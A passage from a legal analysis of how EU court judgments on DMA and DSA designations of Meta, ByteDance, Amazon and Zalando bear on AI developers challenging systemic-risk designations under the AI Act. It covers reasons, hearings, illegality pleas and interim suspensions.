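The Commission's reasoning about the caps did not meet this standard. The Commission wrote that everything depended on the circumstances but did not say which circumstances mattered. It chose to identify businesses by counting power sellers and did not dispute Meta's statement that none remained, but it offered no other method. The decision included three screenshots of recent listings, two from after the caps took effect, but these did not explain the conclusion either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls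 the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (2026) describes the reasoning as hypothetical and incomplete.

In court the Commission made two better arguments, neither of which appeared in its decision. It pointed out that 20 listings a month makes 240 a year, and that a single listing can cover many items. Someone who sells 240 sofas a year is plainly running a business, so the Commission may well have been right that businesses still used Marketplace. The Commission also doubted that the caps could have removed enough businesses to bring their number below 10,000, given how far Marketplace had exceeded that threshold. The court replied that past numbers could not show what kind of service Marketplace was in September 2023.

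DeBandt considers the lack of reasons the more fundamental of the two faults. That seems right, since a proper analysis of the caps would probably have made the mistake about dates harmless. The judges had asked both sides in writing whether the decision adequately explained the effect of the caps. EU courts can raise a lack of reasons on their own initiative, but they leave most other complaints to the applicant.

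*EU court partially sides with Meta* (Desmarais and Hajdari, 2026) calls the ruling largely procedural because Marketplace had already lost its gatekeeper status. Meta had made further changes in December 2023 and January 2024, and the Commission repealed that part of the designation in April 2025. The court let Meta continue its case because the repeal applied only to the future, and Meta had already been subject to the DMA's duties for Marketplace for more than 13 months. The judgment was open to appeal on points of law until about mid-August 2026, so it may not be final.

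Meta's challenge to the Commission's reasons failed in relation to Messenger. Meta argued that the Commission had not discussed Meta's figures on how many daily and monthly Messenger users also used Facebook. But the Commission had attributed the overlap to Meta's own account requirement in its decision. That explanation covered all figures of this kind, so the Commission did not have to discuss each one.

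### Why the complaints about the hearing failed

Meta also argued that the Commission had relied on evidence about Messenger without first letting Meta comment on it. The evidence included a survey by the data company Statista, remarks from a call with investors and references to Messenger's separate apps.

The Commission replied that it had gone beyond what the DMA required by sending Meta a preliminary view. The DMA's article on the right to be heard does not list this type of decision. The General Court rejected the Commission's defence, as it had in ByteDance's case, and held that the right applies even where the legislation does not mention it. A company must be able to comment on all the facts and legal points on which the decision rests, though not on the final position the Commission intends to take.

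Meta still lost. Before its notification it had attended at least six meetings with the Commission and received at least seven requests for information. It then answered the preliminary view in two letters. The judges reviewed the disputed evidence and found that the parties had already discussed each subject. Most of the items also only supported points for which the Commission had other evidence. The Statista survey, for example, confirmed that Messenger was far above the user thresholds, which Meta's own figures already showed. In several instances Meta had never denied the fact itself, only its relevance.

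ByteDance established a breach concerning the finding that TikTok had an ecosystem, but the court upheld the designation because TikTok could be an important gateway without an ecosystem.

These complaints failed because a hearing on the missing points, which concerned the existence of Meta's own apps, would have changed little. On Marketplace, by contrast, Meta had made its point in time and the Commission did not answer it adequately in the decision. The point also concerned a condition that Marketplace had to meet, and nothing else in the decision showed that Marketplace met it.

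### Evidence that the company never saw

A merger case is a better precedent for an AI developer on the right to be heard. In January 2013 the Commission prohibited the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT Express. It relied partly on an econometric model, a statistical calculation of how the merger would affect prices. The Commission had discussed earlier versions of the model with UPS but then changed it without sending UPS the final version. The General Court annulled the prohibition in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in January 2019. UPS only had to show that it would have had even a slight chance of defending itself better, not that the Commission would have decided differently.

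Capability test results can change late in the same way. Suppose the Commission shows a developer the results of a test that allowed one attempt per task, then reruns it with two attempts and relies on the higher score without showing the developer the rerun. The developer would have a strong case, because it could have questioned the second attempt or asked for the leading models' scores under the same rules. Its case would be weak if the Commission had only added a press article confirming user numbers that the developer itself had reported.

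The Court of Justice set out related rules on access to the Commission's file in *Aalborg Portland*, a 2004 cartel case. If the Commission withheld a document that it used against the company, the company must show that the Commission could not have reached the same result without that document. If the withheld document would have helped the company, the company needs to show only that it could have used it in its defence. For a developer, a helpful document might be the results of a test in which the leading models did far better than its own.

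### The procedural rights of AI developers

Article 52 lets a developer submit arguments with its notification, but it does not require the Commission to send preliminary findings or hold a hearing before rejecting them. It also does not require a hearing before the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII.

Article 94 of the AI Act fills part of this gap by giving providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, a law on checking that products are safe and lawful. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision, notify the company without delay and explain how to challenge the decision. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before it decides. In urgent cases involving health, safety or similar public interests, it can act first, but it must then hear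 the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

Whether Article 94 covers designations is open to argument. It appears in the part of the Act on supervision and enforcement, while the designation rules are in an earlier chapter. But its wording favours the developer, because it applies to providers of general-purpose models without naming particular decisions. The Commission would also struggle to justify skipping a hearing on grounds of urgency, since a designation does not itself take a dangerous model off the market.

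The dispute may matter little in practice because Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. It also gives them access to their file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy, and requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. The Meta and ByteDance judgments show that the Commission cannot avoid the right to be heard by pointing to a gap in the legislation.

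The Charter does not help a developer whose model acquires its status directly from the law, because the Commission has not taken any measure. Once the developer submits rebuttal arguments, the Commission has to decide on them. The submission gives the developer a hearing on its own evidence, but not on tests the Commission runs or scientific panel alerts it receives afterwards. A developer would do well to ask, in the notification, for a preliminary view and time to answer it. In Meta's case under the DMA, the Commission gave its preliminary view 23 days after the notification, despite the tight deadline.

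### The detailed rules on hearings and files

The Commission has drawn up detailed procedures for other decisions under the AI Act, but not for designations. Its July 2026 regulation covers evaluations of models and proceedings that may end in a fine. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

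In proceedings that can lead to a fine, the European Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The provider gets access to the file only after receiving those findings. It can then see the documents they mention, with secrets removed, but normally only its outside advisers can see the complete file. If the advisers find something the provider itself needs to see, they have one week to ask for a non-confidential version, which the Commission provides only exceptionally.

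Even the advisers cannot see internal documents and correspondence of the Commission and the scientific panel. This could seriously hinder a developer that wants to know whether panel members disagreed about its model. If the Commission applied the same exclusion to a designation, the developer could still insist on seeing the facts and test results on which the Commission based its decision.

The Commission published a second set of rules in draft on 12 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that these rules would again give companies access to the file only through outside advisers. They cover AI systems built into very large platforms or search engines and AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but not the classification of models. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before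 the end of the year.

The draft implementing regulation would put into practice Article 75d, which the 2026 amendments added. The article, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provides for "negotiated disclosure", in which the company and the AI Office agree on who may see the file. If they cannot agree, the AI Office decides. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Institute broadly supports the safeguards but asks for better protection of third parties that supply information.

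| | Designation of a model | Fine on a model's provider | Non-compliance decision on an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of rights | Charter, and probably Article 94 | Article 101 and the July 2026 regulation | Article 75d and the October 2026 draft |
| Minimum time to comment | Ten working days, if Article 94 applies | 21 days | Ten working days under the Act, except in urgent cases |
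| Access to the file | Under the Charter, with no detailed rules | Complete file for outside advisers only | Through outside advisers, under the draft |
| Status of the detailed rules | None | In force | Draft, with adoption planned for late 2026 |

A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model could face all three procedures. It may use documents it obtains in a fine case only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. A court case about the same model's designation might count as such a proceeding, but the time limit for bringing one will usually have passed before the company obtains the documents.

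Restricting the file to outside advisers protects rival laboratories, whose test results and training methods may be in it. But it also keeps the evidence from the engineers who built the model, who are often the people best able to spot a flaw in its evaluation. This drawback is greater for AI than for most industries. In a designation case, the developer could ask the Commission to let its engineers see the test set-up and its own model's results, and to restrict only the rivals' data to outside advisers.

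### A model changed shortly before designation

The Marketplace ruling is most useful to a developer that changes its model while the Commission is considering a designation. Suppose the Commission tests a model in March and finds its cyber skills close to those of the leading models. In July the developer retrains the model to remove some of those skills, and its score falls from 60% to 35%. The developer sends the Commission the new results. In September the Commission still designates the model based on the March test, adding only that the updated version might still present systemic risk depending on how people use it.

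That decision would have much the same defect as the one on Marketplace. The update does not create a new model under the Commission's guidelines, but the Commission would still have to explain why the model met the legal conditions in September. It could test the new version itself, or find that a little further training restores the lost skills or that customers can still use the March version. Any of these might justify the designation, as long as the Commission put its explanation in the decision and let the developer comment on new evidence.

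The developer should report the change promptly and explain how it affects the Commission's own measure. Meta's argument was strong because it compared its cap of 20 listings with the Commission's figure of 28. A general statement that Marketplace had become less commercial would have been much easier to dismiss. Judges will probably have little sympathy for a developer that changes its model just before the decision without telling anyone, because they consider what the Commission knew or could have found out with proper care.

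Some of the Annex XIII criteria depend on past facts. Training compute is cumulative, so no later restriction can reduce it. The presumption about reach applies once a model "has been made available" to 10,000 registered business users. If a developer had 14,000 such users and cut off access for 8,000 of them before the decision, the Commission could argue that the model had already met the threshold. The developer would answer that the criterion measures the model's impact on the market, which has to exist on the date of the decision. The Marketplace ruling supports the developer, because the DMA expressly sets past periods for its user thresholds and Annex XIII does not. The Commission's argument is still reasonable, given the words "has been made available".

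A developer's case should be strongest when it has withdrawn the model completely from the EU market, because the risk must affect that market. The case is much weaker if the developer has published the model's weights, since anyone who downloaded them can go on using the model. The Commission may also suspect that the developer will bring the model back once the danger of designation has passed. In the Marketplace case, the court accepted that a merely formal change to a service's terms does not normally alter its classification. The Commission can therefore discount a withdrawal that it has good reason to think is temporary, but it must give that reason.

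Changes made after the decision do not make it unlawful, but they can support a request for reassessment.

### When a procedural error is harmless

Judges do not annul a decision for every procedural mistake, and what the company has to show depends on the kind of mistake.

| Fault | What leads to annulment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reason or wrong legal test | The error could have decided the outcome | Marketplace: yes. ByteDance's advertising figures: no |
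| Missing reasons on a necessary condition | Neither the company nor the court can follow the reasoning | Marketplace: yes |
| No chance to comment on evidence | The company might have defended itself better | UPS: yes. Messenger: no |
| Withheld document used against the company | The result depended on that document | – |
| Withheld document that helps the company | The company could have used it in its defence | – |

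A developer can challenge a designation for missing reasons without proving that its model falls outside the systemic-risk class. Meta never had to show that businesses had left Marketplace. But the missing reasons must concern an essential point, and the Commission may be able to adopt a new decision with better reasons.

Whether an error matters will often depend on how the Commission structures its decision. A designation can survive mistakes if other sound reasons support it, as in ByteDance's case. But if the Commission weighs the seven Annex XIII criteria together without saying which were decisive, a court cannot easily tell whether the Commission would have reached the same result without a faulty finding on one of them. A careful Commission would therefore state that the model's capabilities and its reach each justify the designation separately. The developer would then have to defeat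 both grounds, so it should contest both at the hearing, even if one looks much weaker.

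## Challenges to the designation rules themselves

A developer that cannot fault the Commission's reasoning or procedure can still argue that the rule behind the designation is unlawful. Amazon's case under the DSA rested entirely on this argument, because Amazon accepted that it had more than 45 million users. Zalando made the same argument but also disputed its user count. Both companies lost in the General Court.

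### How a plea of illegality works

The deadline for suing over the AI Act itself passed in 2024. However, a developer challenging its designation can still argue that the general rule on which the decision is based is invalid, using a plea of illegality under Article 277 TFEU. If the General Court agrees, it refuses to apply the rule in that case and annuls the decision. The rule formally stays in force, though the Commission would struggle to apply it to anyone else.

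*Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025) limits the plea to provisions that form the basis of the decision or have a direct legal connection with it. A developer whose rebuttal the Commission rejects can therefore attack the compute presumption. A developer whose smaller model the Commission designates under Annex XIII probably cannot, because that decision does not apply the presumption. It should attack Article 51(1)(b) and the Annex instead. Either developer can argue, as Amazon did, that the classification rule is unlawful because of the duties it triggers.

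Judges give the legislature even more latitude than they give the Commission. Parliament and the Council make political, economic and social choices, often on complex subjects, and a court will normally fault such a choice only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its purpose. A challenger cannot win just by showing that a milder rule was available.

### Amazon's case

Amazon relied on five rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights: the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property, equality before the law, freedom of expression, and respect for private life, which also protects companies' confidential information.

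Most of the argument concerned the freedom to conduct a business. The court agreed that the DSA interferes with this freedom, because a very large platform must assess its risks, adapt its service where necessary, pay for an independent audit and give researchers data, which can be expensive and technically difficult. The dispute was about whether the interference was justified.

Amazon challenged the designation rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA), arguing that online marketplaces pose no systemic risk. It said that banks form a system because one bank's failure can cause others, whereas online marketplaces do not depend on one another. The court answered that the DSA addresses risks to society as a whole, which a single platform can create if it reaches enough people. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression describes this as the first judgment to clarify what "systemic risk" means in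 the DSA.

Amazon also argued that advertisements and reviews on a marketplace mostly concern products, so they pose little threat to elections or public health. The court cited Amazon's own advertising terms, which prohibited political campaigning, religious advocacy and discriminatory content, as a sign that people could use the site for such purposes. Amazon accepted that sellers could offer illegal products, but said this was more likely on small marketplaces, which care less about their reputation. The court noted that a large marketplace makes a dangerous product available to more people, and that effective checks in the past did not rule out future harm.

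The Commission is likely to use an AI developer's documents in the same way. A usage policy that forbids customers from seeking help with weapons, or a safety framework that describes how a model might assist a cyberattack, is some evidence that the developer considers the risk real.

Amazon next argued that the legislature could have chosen less burdensome rules, such as exempting marketplaces, using qualitative criteria or adopting a presumption like the DMA's. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the DSA, but concluded that deciding case by case would be slower, more expensive and less predictable. Amazon did not dispute the extra time and cost, and the court considered that enough to reject the argument. Amazon also wanted to open its archive of advertisements only to researchers and authorities. The court replied that this would prevent consumers, journalists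 and consumer groups from checking the advertisements themselves.

Amazon's evidence on costs was weak. The company called the costs significant but did not estimate what changing its computer systems would cost, even in the economic study it submitted. The study cited research from 1953 to show that competitors could copy successful advertisements, but the court doubted that the research's conclusions applied to online platforms. In any case, the court held that consumer protection can justify even significant costs. King and Van Standen (2025) conclude in *Amazon v Commission* that a provider needs compelling evidence as well as an argument that the duties are manifestly inappropriate.

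Amazon's property argument failed because the duties are mainly administrative burdens and Amazon still owns its platform, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon's action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025).

On equality, Amazon compared large marketplaces with several other businesses.

| Compared with | Amazon's argument | The court's answer |
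|---|---|---|
| Social networks and search engines | They create risks that marketplaces do not, so they need different rules | Large marketplaces can create many of the same risks |
| Cloud and web-hosting services | They resemble marketplaces in how they spread information, yet the DSA does not treat them as platforms | Showing information to the public is only a minor feature of the exempt services |
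| Smaller marketplaces | Illegal products are more common there | A large marketplace can expose far more people |
| Platforms in a single member state | They may reach much of one country but escape the duties | They are less likely to create risks at EU level |
| Online retailers | Consumers buy from them in the same way | A retailer knows what it displays, while a marketplace can spread other people's illegal content unknowingly and without liability |

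The court held that the threshold of 45 million users was neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate, because the legislature could reasonably expect platforms of that size to create risks on a different scale from smaller ones.

Amazon argued that the duty to offer recommendations not based on profiling infringed its freedom of expression. The court accepted that the duty restricts how Amazon presents products, but found that the legislature was entitled to give customers the choice, and that they can still choose recommendations based on profiling.

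For confidential information, the court applied a stricter test and asked whether the interference went beyond what was strictly necessary. Amazon still lost. Advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue, the archive did not reveal how well an advertisement had worked, and researchers had to show that they could keep data secure. Amazon had not suggested an alternative to giving researchers access. An AI developer that objects to disclosing training details should therefore plead confidentiality separately and propose a less intrusive but equally effective form of disclosure.

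Amazon pointed out that the archive must name individuals who pay for advertisements, and the court replied that these individuals could set up a company to avoid this. That answer may not suit every platform. The operators of Pornhub and Stripchat have also challenged the archive duty. King and Van Standen expect that later cases may have to deal with the danger of "doxing", the malicious exposure of someone's identity.

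### Zalando's pleas and the two appeals

Zalando argued that the DSA's designation rules breached the principles of legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. Legal certainty requires laws to be clear enough for people to know their obligations. Zalando complained that the DSA did not explain how to count users, that the Commission had not filled the gap with a delegated act, and that the DMA was more detailed. A&L Goodbody reports that the General Court held that rules must be clear and precise but need not remove all doubt. The DSA was not unlawful because it let providers choose a counting method or because the DMA had more detailed rules.

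Shortly after Zalando sued in June 2023, its chief executive, Robert Gentz, complained of "unequal treatment", according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. He said the Commission had counted Zalando's visitors but other companies' users. The court rejected the plea of unequal treatment. A&L Goodbody reads the judgment to mean that if other providers miscounted their users, the fault lay in how they applied the DSA, not in the DSA itself.

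Zalando argued that the rules were disproportionate because a platform's number of users does not show whether it is dangerous. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court considered it enough that a marketplace of this size can expose a significant part of the population to dangerous or illegal products. The court also found that it was not disproportionate to count customers who had never seen a partner's products, since Zalando had been free to exclude them.

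Both companies have appealed. *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (MLex, 2026) lists six grounds in Zalando's appeal (C-724/25 P). One is legal certainty, and the other five concern whether Zalando is a platform, how the court applied the rules on hosting, the presumption about exposure, the burden of proof and the rights of the defence. Amazon's appeal is therefore more likely to produce a ruling on how far Charter rights limit a designation rule. It became public in early 2026 (Tar, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, 2026). Neither appeal had produced a known judgment by early December 2026.

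### Academic criticism of systemic risk

Amazon's comparison with banks has some academic support. Hacker and colleagues trace the concept of systemic risk to finance, where researchers study how a failure spreads between connected institutions. They argue that the AI Act focuses on the most advanced individual models and so may miss the danger of many models failing in the same way, or of failures in AI systems that governments and large platforms depend on. In their view, the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act.

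Carey criticises the Act's all-or-nothing classification of general-purpose models as a departure from proportionate, risk-based regulation. The Act sorts AI systems into several tiers of risk, but it classifies general-purpose models only by whether they present systemic risk.

These criticisms would be hard to turn into a successful plea. The legislature can give a term its own meaning, and the AI Act defines systemic risk expressly, so a court is unlikely to insist on the meaning used in finance. Hacker and colleagues' proposed reforms would also extend supervision to more kinds of risk, which is of little use to a developer trying to avoid it. Carey's objection is more useful because it concerns proportionality, although the DSA also applies the same duties to every platform above its threshold.

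### Compute as a proxy for risk

A developer could argue that training compute is too poor a guide to capability, let alone to harm, for the threshold of 10^25 operations to be lawful. Hacker and colleagues warn that the threshold may catch models that took a lot of computation to train but play little part in society, while missing small models used in critical infrastructure. Carey adds that developers can shift computation from training to answering questions, so a model could become more capable while its training compute fell.

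The DSA rulings suggest that a court would tolerate these flaws. A count of users is also a rough guide to danger, but the rulings upheld it because the legislature is allowed to prefer a simple number that authorities can apply quickly. Showing that some dangerous models fall below the threshold would not help a developer much either, since the Commission can designate those models under Annex XIII.

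The reasoning in the Amazon judgment does not transfer directly to the AI Act's training-compute threshold. The DSA's threshold is based on the number of users, which measures part of the harm. If someone sells a dangerous toy on a marketplace, having more users exposes more people to it. Training compute only helps to predict capability, and capability only helps to predict risk.

The AI Act makes up for some of this weakness with a rebuttable presumption, which Amazon wanted and the DSA lacks. It also allows the Commission to assess capabilities directly. A court can more easily accept a crude threshold if a wrongly classified developer has a real chance to escape designation. EU courts prefer to interpret a law consistently with the Charter, if its wording allows, rather than declare it invalid. As a fallback, the developer could therefore argue that the threshold is proportionate only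 if the Commission does not demand nearly impossible proof under Article 52. A court is more likely to accept that argument than to strike the threshold down.

A developer might also argue that the threshold has become outdated. Carey compares this to EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later found that removing the large fish weakened the stock. But judges normally assess a law on the information available when the legislature adopted it. In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow*, a 2006 case about slaughtering cattle to control mad cow disease, the Court of Justice said that the institutions were responsible for amending the rules in light of new information. The AI Act gives the Commission the task of updating the threshold, and a company generally cannot sue to force it to adopt a general measure.

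The developer may do better to question whether the legislature had enough evidence. In Amazon's case, the General Court cited a Court of Justice judgment of 4 October 2024 on road haulage when it said that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment. But in that judgment, the Court of Justice also annulled a rule requiring lorries to return to their base every eight weeks, because Parliament and the Council could not show that they had enough information to judge whether the rule was proportionate.

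The AI Act's threshold has a similar history. The Commission published its impact assessment with its original proposal in 2021, and the legislature added the rules on systemic-risk models late in the negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT. Parliament and the Council would have to show what they knew about the link between compute and capability. They may well be able to, since researchers had published a good deal on it by 2023. But with this argument, the developer would not have to prove that another threshold would have been better.

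### Whether Annex XIII is too vague

A developer could argue that it cannot know in advance whether its model will qualify, because the criteria in Annex XIII are unweighted and the definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve. Carey criticises both features.

The court in Zalando's case held that a law need not remove all doubt. EU courts also accept open-ended rules, even where a breach leads to a fine, if a company can reasonably foresee their effect with professional advice. An AI developer can use the Commission's guidelines, and judges can clarify the criteria by interpreting them.

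The two laws still differ, because Zalando knew that the threshold was 45 million users and complained only about how to count them, whereas no number determines the result under Annex XIII. The developer can also point out that the Commission rejected qualitative criteria for the DSA partly because they could create legal uncertainty. This makes it harder for the Commission to dismiss the complaint as fanciful, though it does not make such criteria unlawful.

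The complaint is weaker for a designation under Annex XIII because it takes effect only through a decision. Until then, the developer does not have to guess whether the extra duties apply on that ground. The uncertainty is more serious when a model is below the compute threshold but may have high-impact capabilities. A model with those capabilities has systemic-risk status by law, so the developer must compare its model with competitors' models and decide for itself whether to notify the Commission. If the Commission fined it for getting this wrong, a plea based on legal certainty would have a better chance. The Commission could reply that the requirement of intent or negligence already protects developers who make honest mistakes.

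### Models of similar ability

Suppose two models perform equally well on every relevant test. One developer used 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train its model, while the other chose its training data more carefully and needed only 8 × 10^24. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities only for the first model. Its developer could argue that the law penalises it for an inefficient training method that makes its model no more dangerous.

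This is a better equality argument than Amazon's because the two models are equally capable, and capability is what the AI Act's threshold is supposed to indicate. Large and small marketplaces, by contrast, differ in how many people they reach, which is the basis of the DSA's threshold.

But the same legal definition covers both models, whether or not the presumption applies. The difference in treatment is therefore mainly in who bears the burden of proof, and the legislature can justify it by the need for a figure that developers can calculate during training.

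EU courts have accepted larger differences in treatment for practical reasons. In *Arcelor* (2008), the Court of Justice allowed the EU to include steel plants in its emissions trading scheme while leaving out chemical and aluminium plants. It considered the industries comparable but let the legislature introduce a new and complex scheme step by step.

An equal-treatment argument may be more useful against the Commission's decision than against the Act. A developer cannot escape a correct classification by showing that a competitor wrongly avoided one, because EU law does not allow a company to rely on an unlawful advantage given to someone else. But the developer can object if the Commission tested the two models under different conditions, or refused a kind of evidence from the developer that it accepted from the competitor.

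### Choices left to the Commission

Article 290 TFEU reserves the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature. In a 2012 case on the surveillance of sea borders, the Court of Justice held that these include rules that require political choices or seriously interfere with fundamental rights. A developer could argue that the Commission's power to change the compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria lets it decide which companies the rules cover, and that this choice is an essential element. Carey expects the Commission to use the power often because training compute is growing so quickly.

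Neither DSA judgment settles the point. The DSA also lets the Commission adjust its threshold, but only to keep it at 10% of the EU population when that population changes by at least 5%. The legislature chose the 10% share, so the Commission only has to recalculate the threshold. Under the AI Act, the Commission must judge what the "state of the art" requires, which gives it much more discretion.

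The Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act would probably survive a challenge. The legislature defined systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, set the initial threshold, and allowed changes only to keep up with technology. Parliament and the Council can also block each delegated act. A developer has a better chance of showing that a particular delegated act goes beyond those limits. Carey reports that about 25 models exceeded 10^25 operations in 2025, while 63 had reached 10^24 by the end of 2024. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24, the presumption would cover many more models, some of them well behind the frontier. The developer could then argue that the Commission had changed the meaning of "most advanced" instead of updating a measurement.

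*Dyson* shows how such a challenge can succeed. An EU directive required energy labels to reflect how much power an appliance consumes during use, but a Commission delegated act had laboratories test vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container. Dyson objected that bagged cleaners lose suction as they fill up. In 2018 the General Court annulled the act because reflecting normal use was an essential element of the directive and the test did not do so. A developer could make the same argument if the Commission added a benchmark that did not measure high-impact capabilities, for example one that a much weaker model could pass by memorising the answers.

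Dyson challenged the delegated act directly. An AI developer whose model would clearly gain systemic-risk status under a new threshold should consider doing the same, because the *TWD* rule might otherwise prevent it from contesting the threshold's validity later.

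## Suspending a designation, and what follows from winning

A developer that challenges a designation must comply with it while the case is pending. Under Article 278 TFEU, bringing an action does not suspend the decision, because EU acts are presumed lawful until a court rules otherwise. The developer can ask for a temporary order suspending all or part of the decision (interim measures), but companies rarely get one.

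An AI developer would also have less time to seek a suspension than earlier applicants had. A gatekeeper's duties begin six months after designation, and a very large platform's begin after four. Article 52 of the AI Act gives the provider of a newly designated model no such period.

### The three conditions

The President of the General Court normally decides requests to suspend a designation, often without a hearing. The court can grant a suspension only if the company has an arguable case, the matter is urgent, and the company's interest in a suspension outweighs the interest in applying the decision at once.

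The requirement to show an arguable case is the easiest to meet. One argument is enough if it raises a serious disagreement that the judge cannot settle in a quick examination. Many disputes about a model's capabilities would meet that test.

Urgency is much harder to prove. The company must show that it would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the main judgment. In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023), the General Court explained that financial loss rarely qualifies because the company can claim compensation later. The main exceptions are a loss that threatens the company's survival and the loss of a large market share that structural or legal obstacles would prevent it from regaining. The judge considers the resources of the whole group, including its shareholders. Loss can also count as irreparable if nobody could measure it. The judge considers harm to customers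 only when weighing the competing interests.

In that last step, the judge asks whether annulling the decision later could still reverse the effects of applying it now. The judge also considers how far a suspension would hold back the law's aims if the company eventually lost.

### ByteDance's request

ByteDance applied for interim measures on 20 November 2023, four days after it sued and about three and a half months before its duties began. It objected mainly to having to give the Commission an audited description of how TikTok profiles consumers and publish an overview, and to needing users' consent before combining their TikTok data with data from other services. ByteDance said the consent requirement would hold back its expansion into a new market.

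The General Court (2024) refused the request on 9 February 2024. On secrecy, the President noted that the full description would go to the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, not to the public. ByteDance would write the public overview itself and could leave out business secrets. If the Commission later demanded more, ByteDance could challenge that demand separately. ByteDance also had not explained what the secret information was or how much it would help competitors, some of which had to make the same disclosures.

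ByteDance's argument about consent depended on many users refusing, but it offered no evidence that they would. It gave almost no financial figures and said the loss could not be quantified, yet supplied an estimate. It also had not asked the Commission to suspend the duties in question, which the DMA allows when a duty endangers a gatekeeper's economic viability. Because the request was not urgent, the President did not examine the other two conditions.

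### Amazon's temporary success

Amazon came closer. It sued over its DSA designation on 5 July 2023 and applied for interim measures the next day. It wanted to avoid the duties to offer customers recommendations not based on profiling and to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. On 28 July the General Court's Vice-President suspended the decision until the court could rule on the request.

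On 27 September the President refused to suspend the duty on recommendations. Amazon had estimated its loss at between $500 million and $3.8 billion. This estimate weakened its case, because a company that can quantify its loss can claim that amount as damages. Amazon did not suggest that the loss would endanger the group.

The President suspended publication of the archive, but Amazon had to keep compiling it. The archive would show how long each advertisement ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. A later judgment could not undo the disclosure once competitors had read this information.

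The Commission appealed, and in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union set the suspension aside on 27 March because the President of the General Court had relied on Amazon's answer to a written question about confidentiality without letting the Commission respond. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice then decided the request afresh, and again found that Amazon had an arguable case. The Vice-President also found that the leak of Amazon's secrets would be irreparable, because nobody could identify everyone who had read the archive or work out what each reader had gained.

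The Vice-President weighed the interests and found against Amazon. The archive needed constant updating, so an annulment would still let Amazon keep its later campaigns secret. Advertising brought in only a small part of Amazon's revenue, and the company's existence was not at stake. A suspension could delay part of a central EU law for several years and free Amazon from a duty that comparable platforms had to meet.

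Amazon also asked for 28 days to publish the archive if it lost. The Vice-President rejected the request as inadmissible because Amazon had not made it at first instance. A developer should therefore include a request for time to comply in its original application.

A&L Goodbody's *EU Courts again refuse interim measures to suspend DSA obligations* (2024) reports that the General Court relied on the Amazon order to refuse requests from two operators of pornography sites, Aylo and WebGroup, to suspend the same duty. Aylo appealed, relying on the risk to third parties, and lost on 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice dismissed Aylo appeal in lawsuit challenging designation*.

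### Harm that an AI developer could plead

The disclosure of model secrets looks like the best argument for suspension, since a developer cannot make its weights or training methods secret again once a competitor has them. But the AI Act mostly requires providers of systemic-risk models to give sensitive information to the AI Office, not to publish it. ByteDance's argument failed for much the same reason.

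A developer has a better chance of obtaining a suspension if the Commission demands access to the weights or source code. The developer would have to identify the files, say who would see them and where they would be stored, and explain how a leak could happen. Such a demand requires a separate decision, so the developer should challenge that decision and ask the court to suspend it. If the developer relies on a possible future demand when asking the court to suspend the designation, the judge will probably call the harm hypothetical.

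The developer could then distinguish Amazon's case. Amazon's archive kept growing, so an annulment would still have protected its future advertisements. A leak of the model's weights would expose all of them at once, so a later annulment would do little to help. The developer would improve its chances further by making a narrow request, for example that the Commission's experts examine the model only on the developer's premises until the judgment.

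A large laboratory's compliance costs are a weak argument for suspension. If a developer with an annual turnover of €2 billion spends €40 million on evaluations and security, it loses a known amount, 2% of its turnover. A start-up with a few months of cash left could argue that the same bill would close it down, but it would need to prove this with accounts and explain why its investors could not help.

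Loss of customers is also hard to rely on, because the developer would have to show that it could not win them back after an annulment. Many businesses can switch between models fairly easily, so it is plausible that they would leave but also that they could return.

Even if it proved irreparable harm, the developer might lose on the balance of interests. In 1999 the President of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban on Pfizer's antibiotic virginiamycin, giving public health priority over the company's economic losses. The Commission would make the same argument about a model that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. The developer's best answer would be to offer its own safeguards during the case.

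If a model has systemic-risk status through the compute presumption and the Commission rejects the developer's rebuttal, suspending that rejection would not help the developer, because the model would still have the status by law. EU judges generally refuse to suspend negative decisions for this reason, as the Court of Justice explained in *Moccia Irme* in 1997. The developer would have to ask for a temporary exemption from its duties, which is a bigger request because even winning the main case would not directly give it an exemption.

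### How long a challenge takes

Without a suspension, the value of winning depends heavily on how soon the judgment comes. The table's filing dates come from the court's orders on ByteDance and Amazon, Digital Policy Alert's *Filed lawsuit against the European Commission's designation of Zalando*, and Ground News' *EU Court Partially Sides with Meta in Blow to European Commission*, which gives only the month for Meta.

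| Company | Action filed | General Court judgment | Duration | Appeal, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 16 November 2023 | 17 July 2024 | 8 months, expedited | Pending for more than 26 months |
| Zalando | 27 June 2023 | 3 September 2025 | 26 months | Pending for almost 13 months |
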